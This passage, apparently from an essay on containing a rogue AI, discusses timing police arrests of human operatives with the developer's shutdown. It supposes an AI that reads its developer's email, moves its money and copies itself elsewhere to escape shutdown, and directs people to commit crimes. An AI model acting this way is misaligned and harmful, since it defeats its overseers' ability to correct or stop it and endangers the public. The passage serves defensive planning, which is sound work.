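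The developer may be embarrassed by what its model has done and want to shut the model down quietly before anyone has traced the operatives. The AI may also be able to read the developer's email and chat, in which case the group would have to plan without using them.

The police should make arrests on the same day the developer shuts down the AI. If the arrests come first, the AI can move its money and copy itself elsewhere. If the shutdown comes first, operatives who already have their instructions may carry them out, or hurry, as Rauf's accomplice reportedly told the airline plotters to do. Police would need to reach the dangerous operatives within hours and warn the rest that the work they had accepted was part of a crime.
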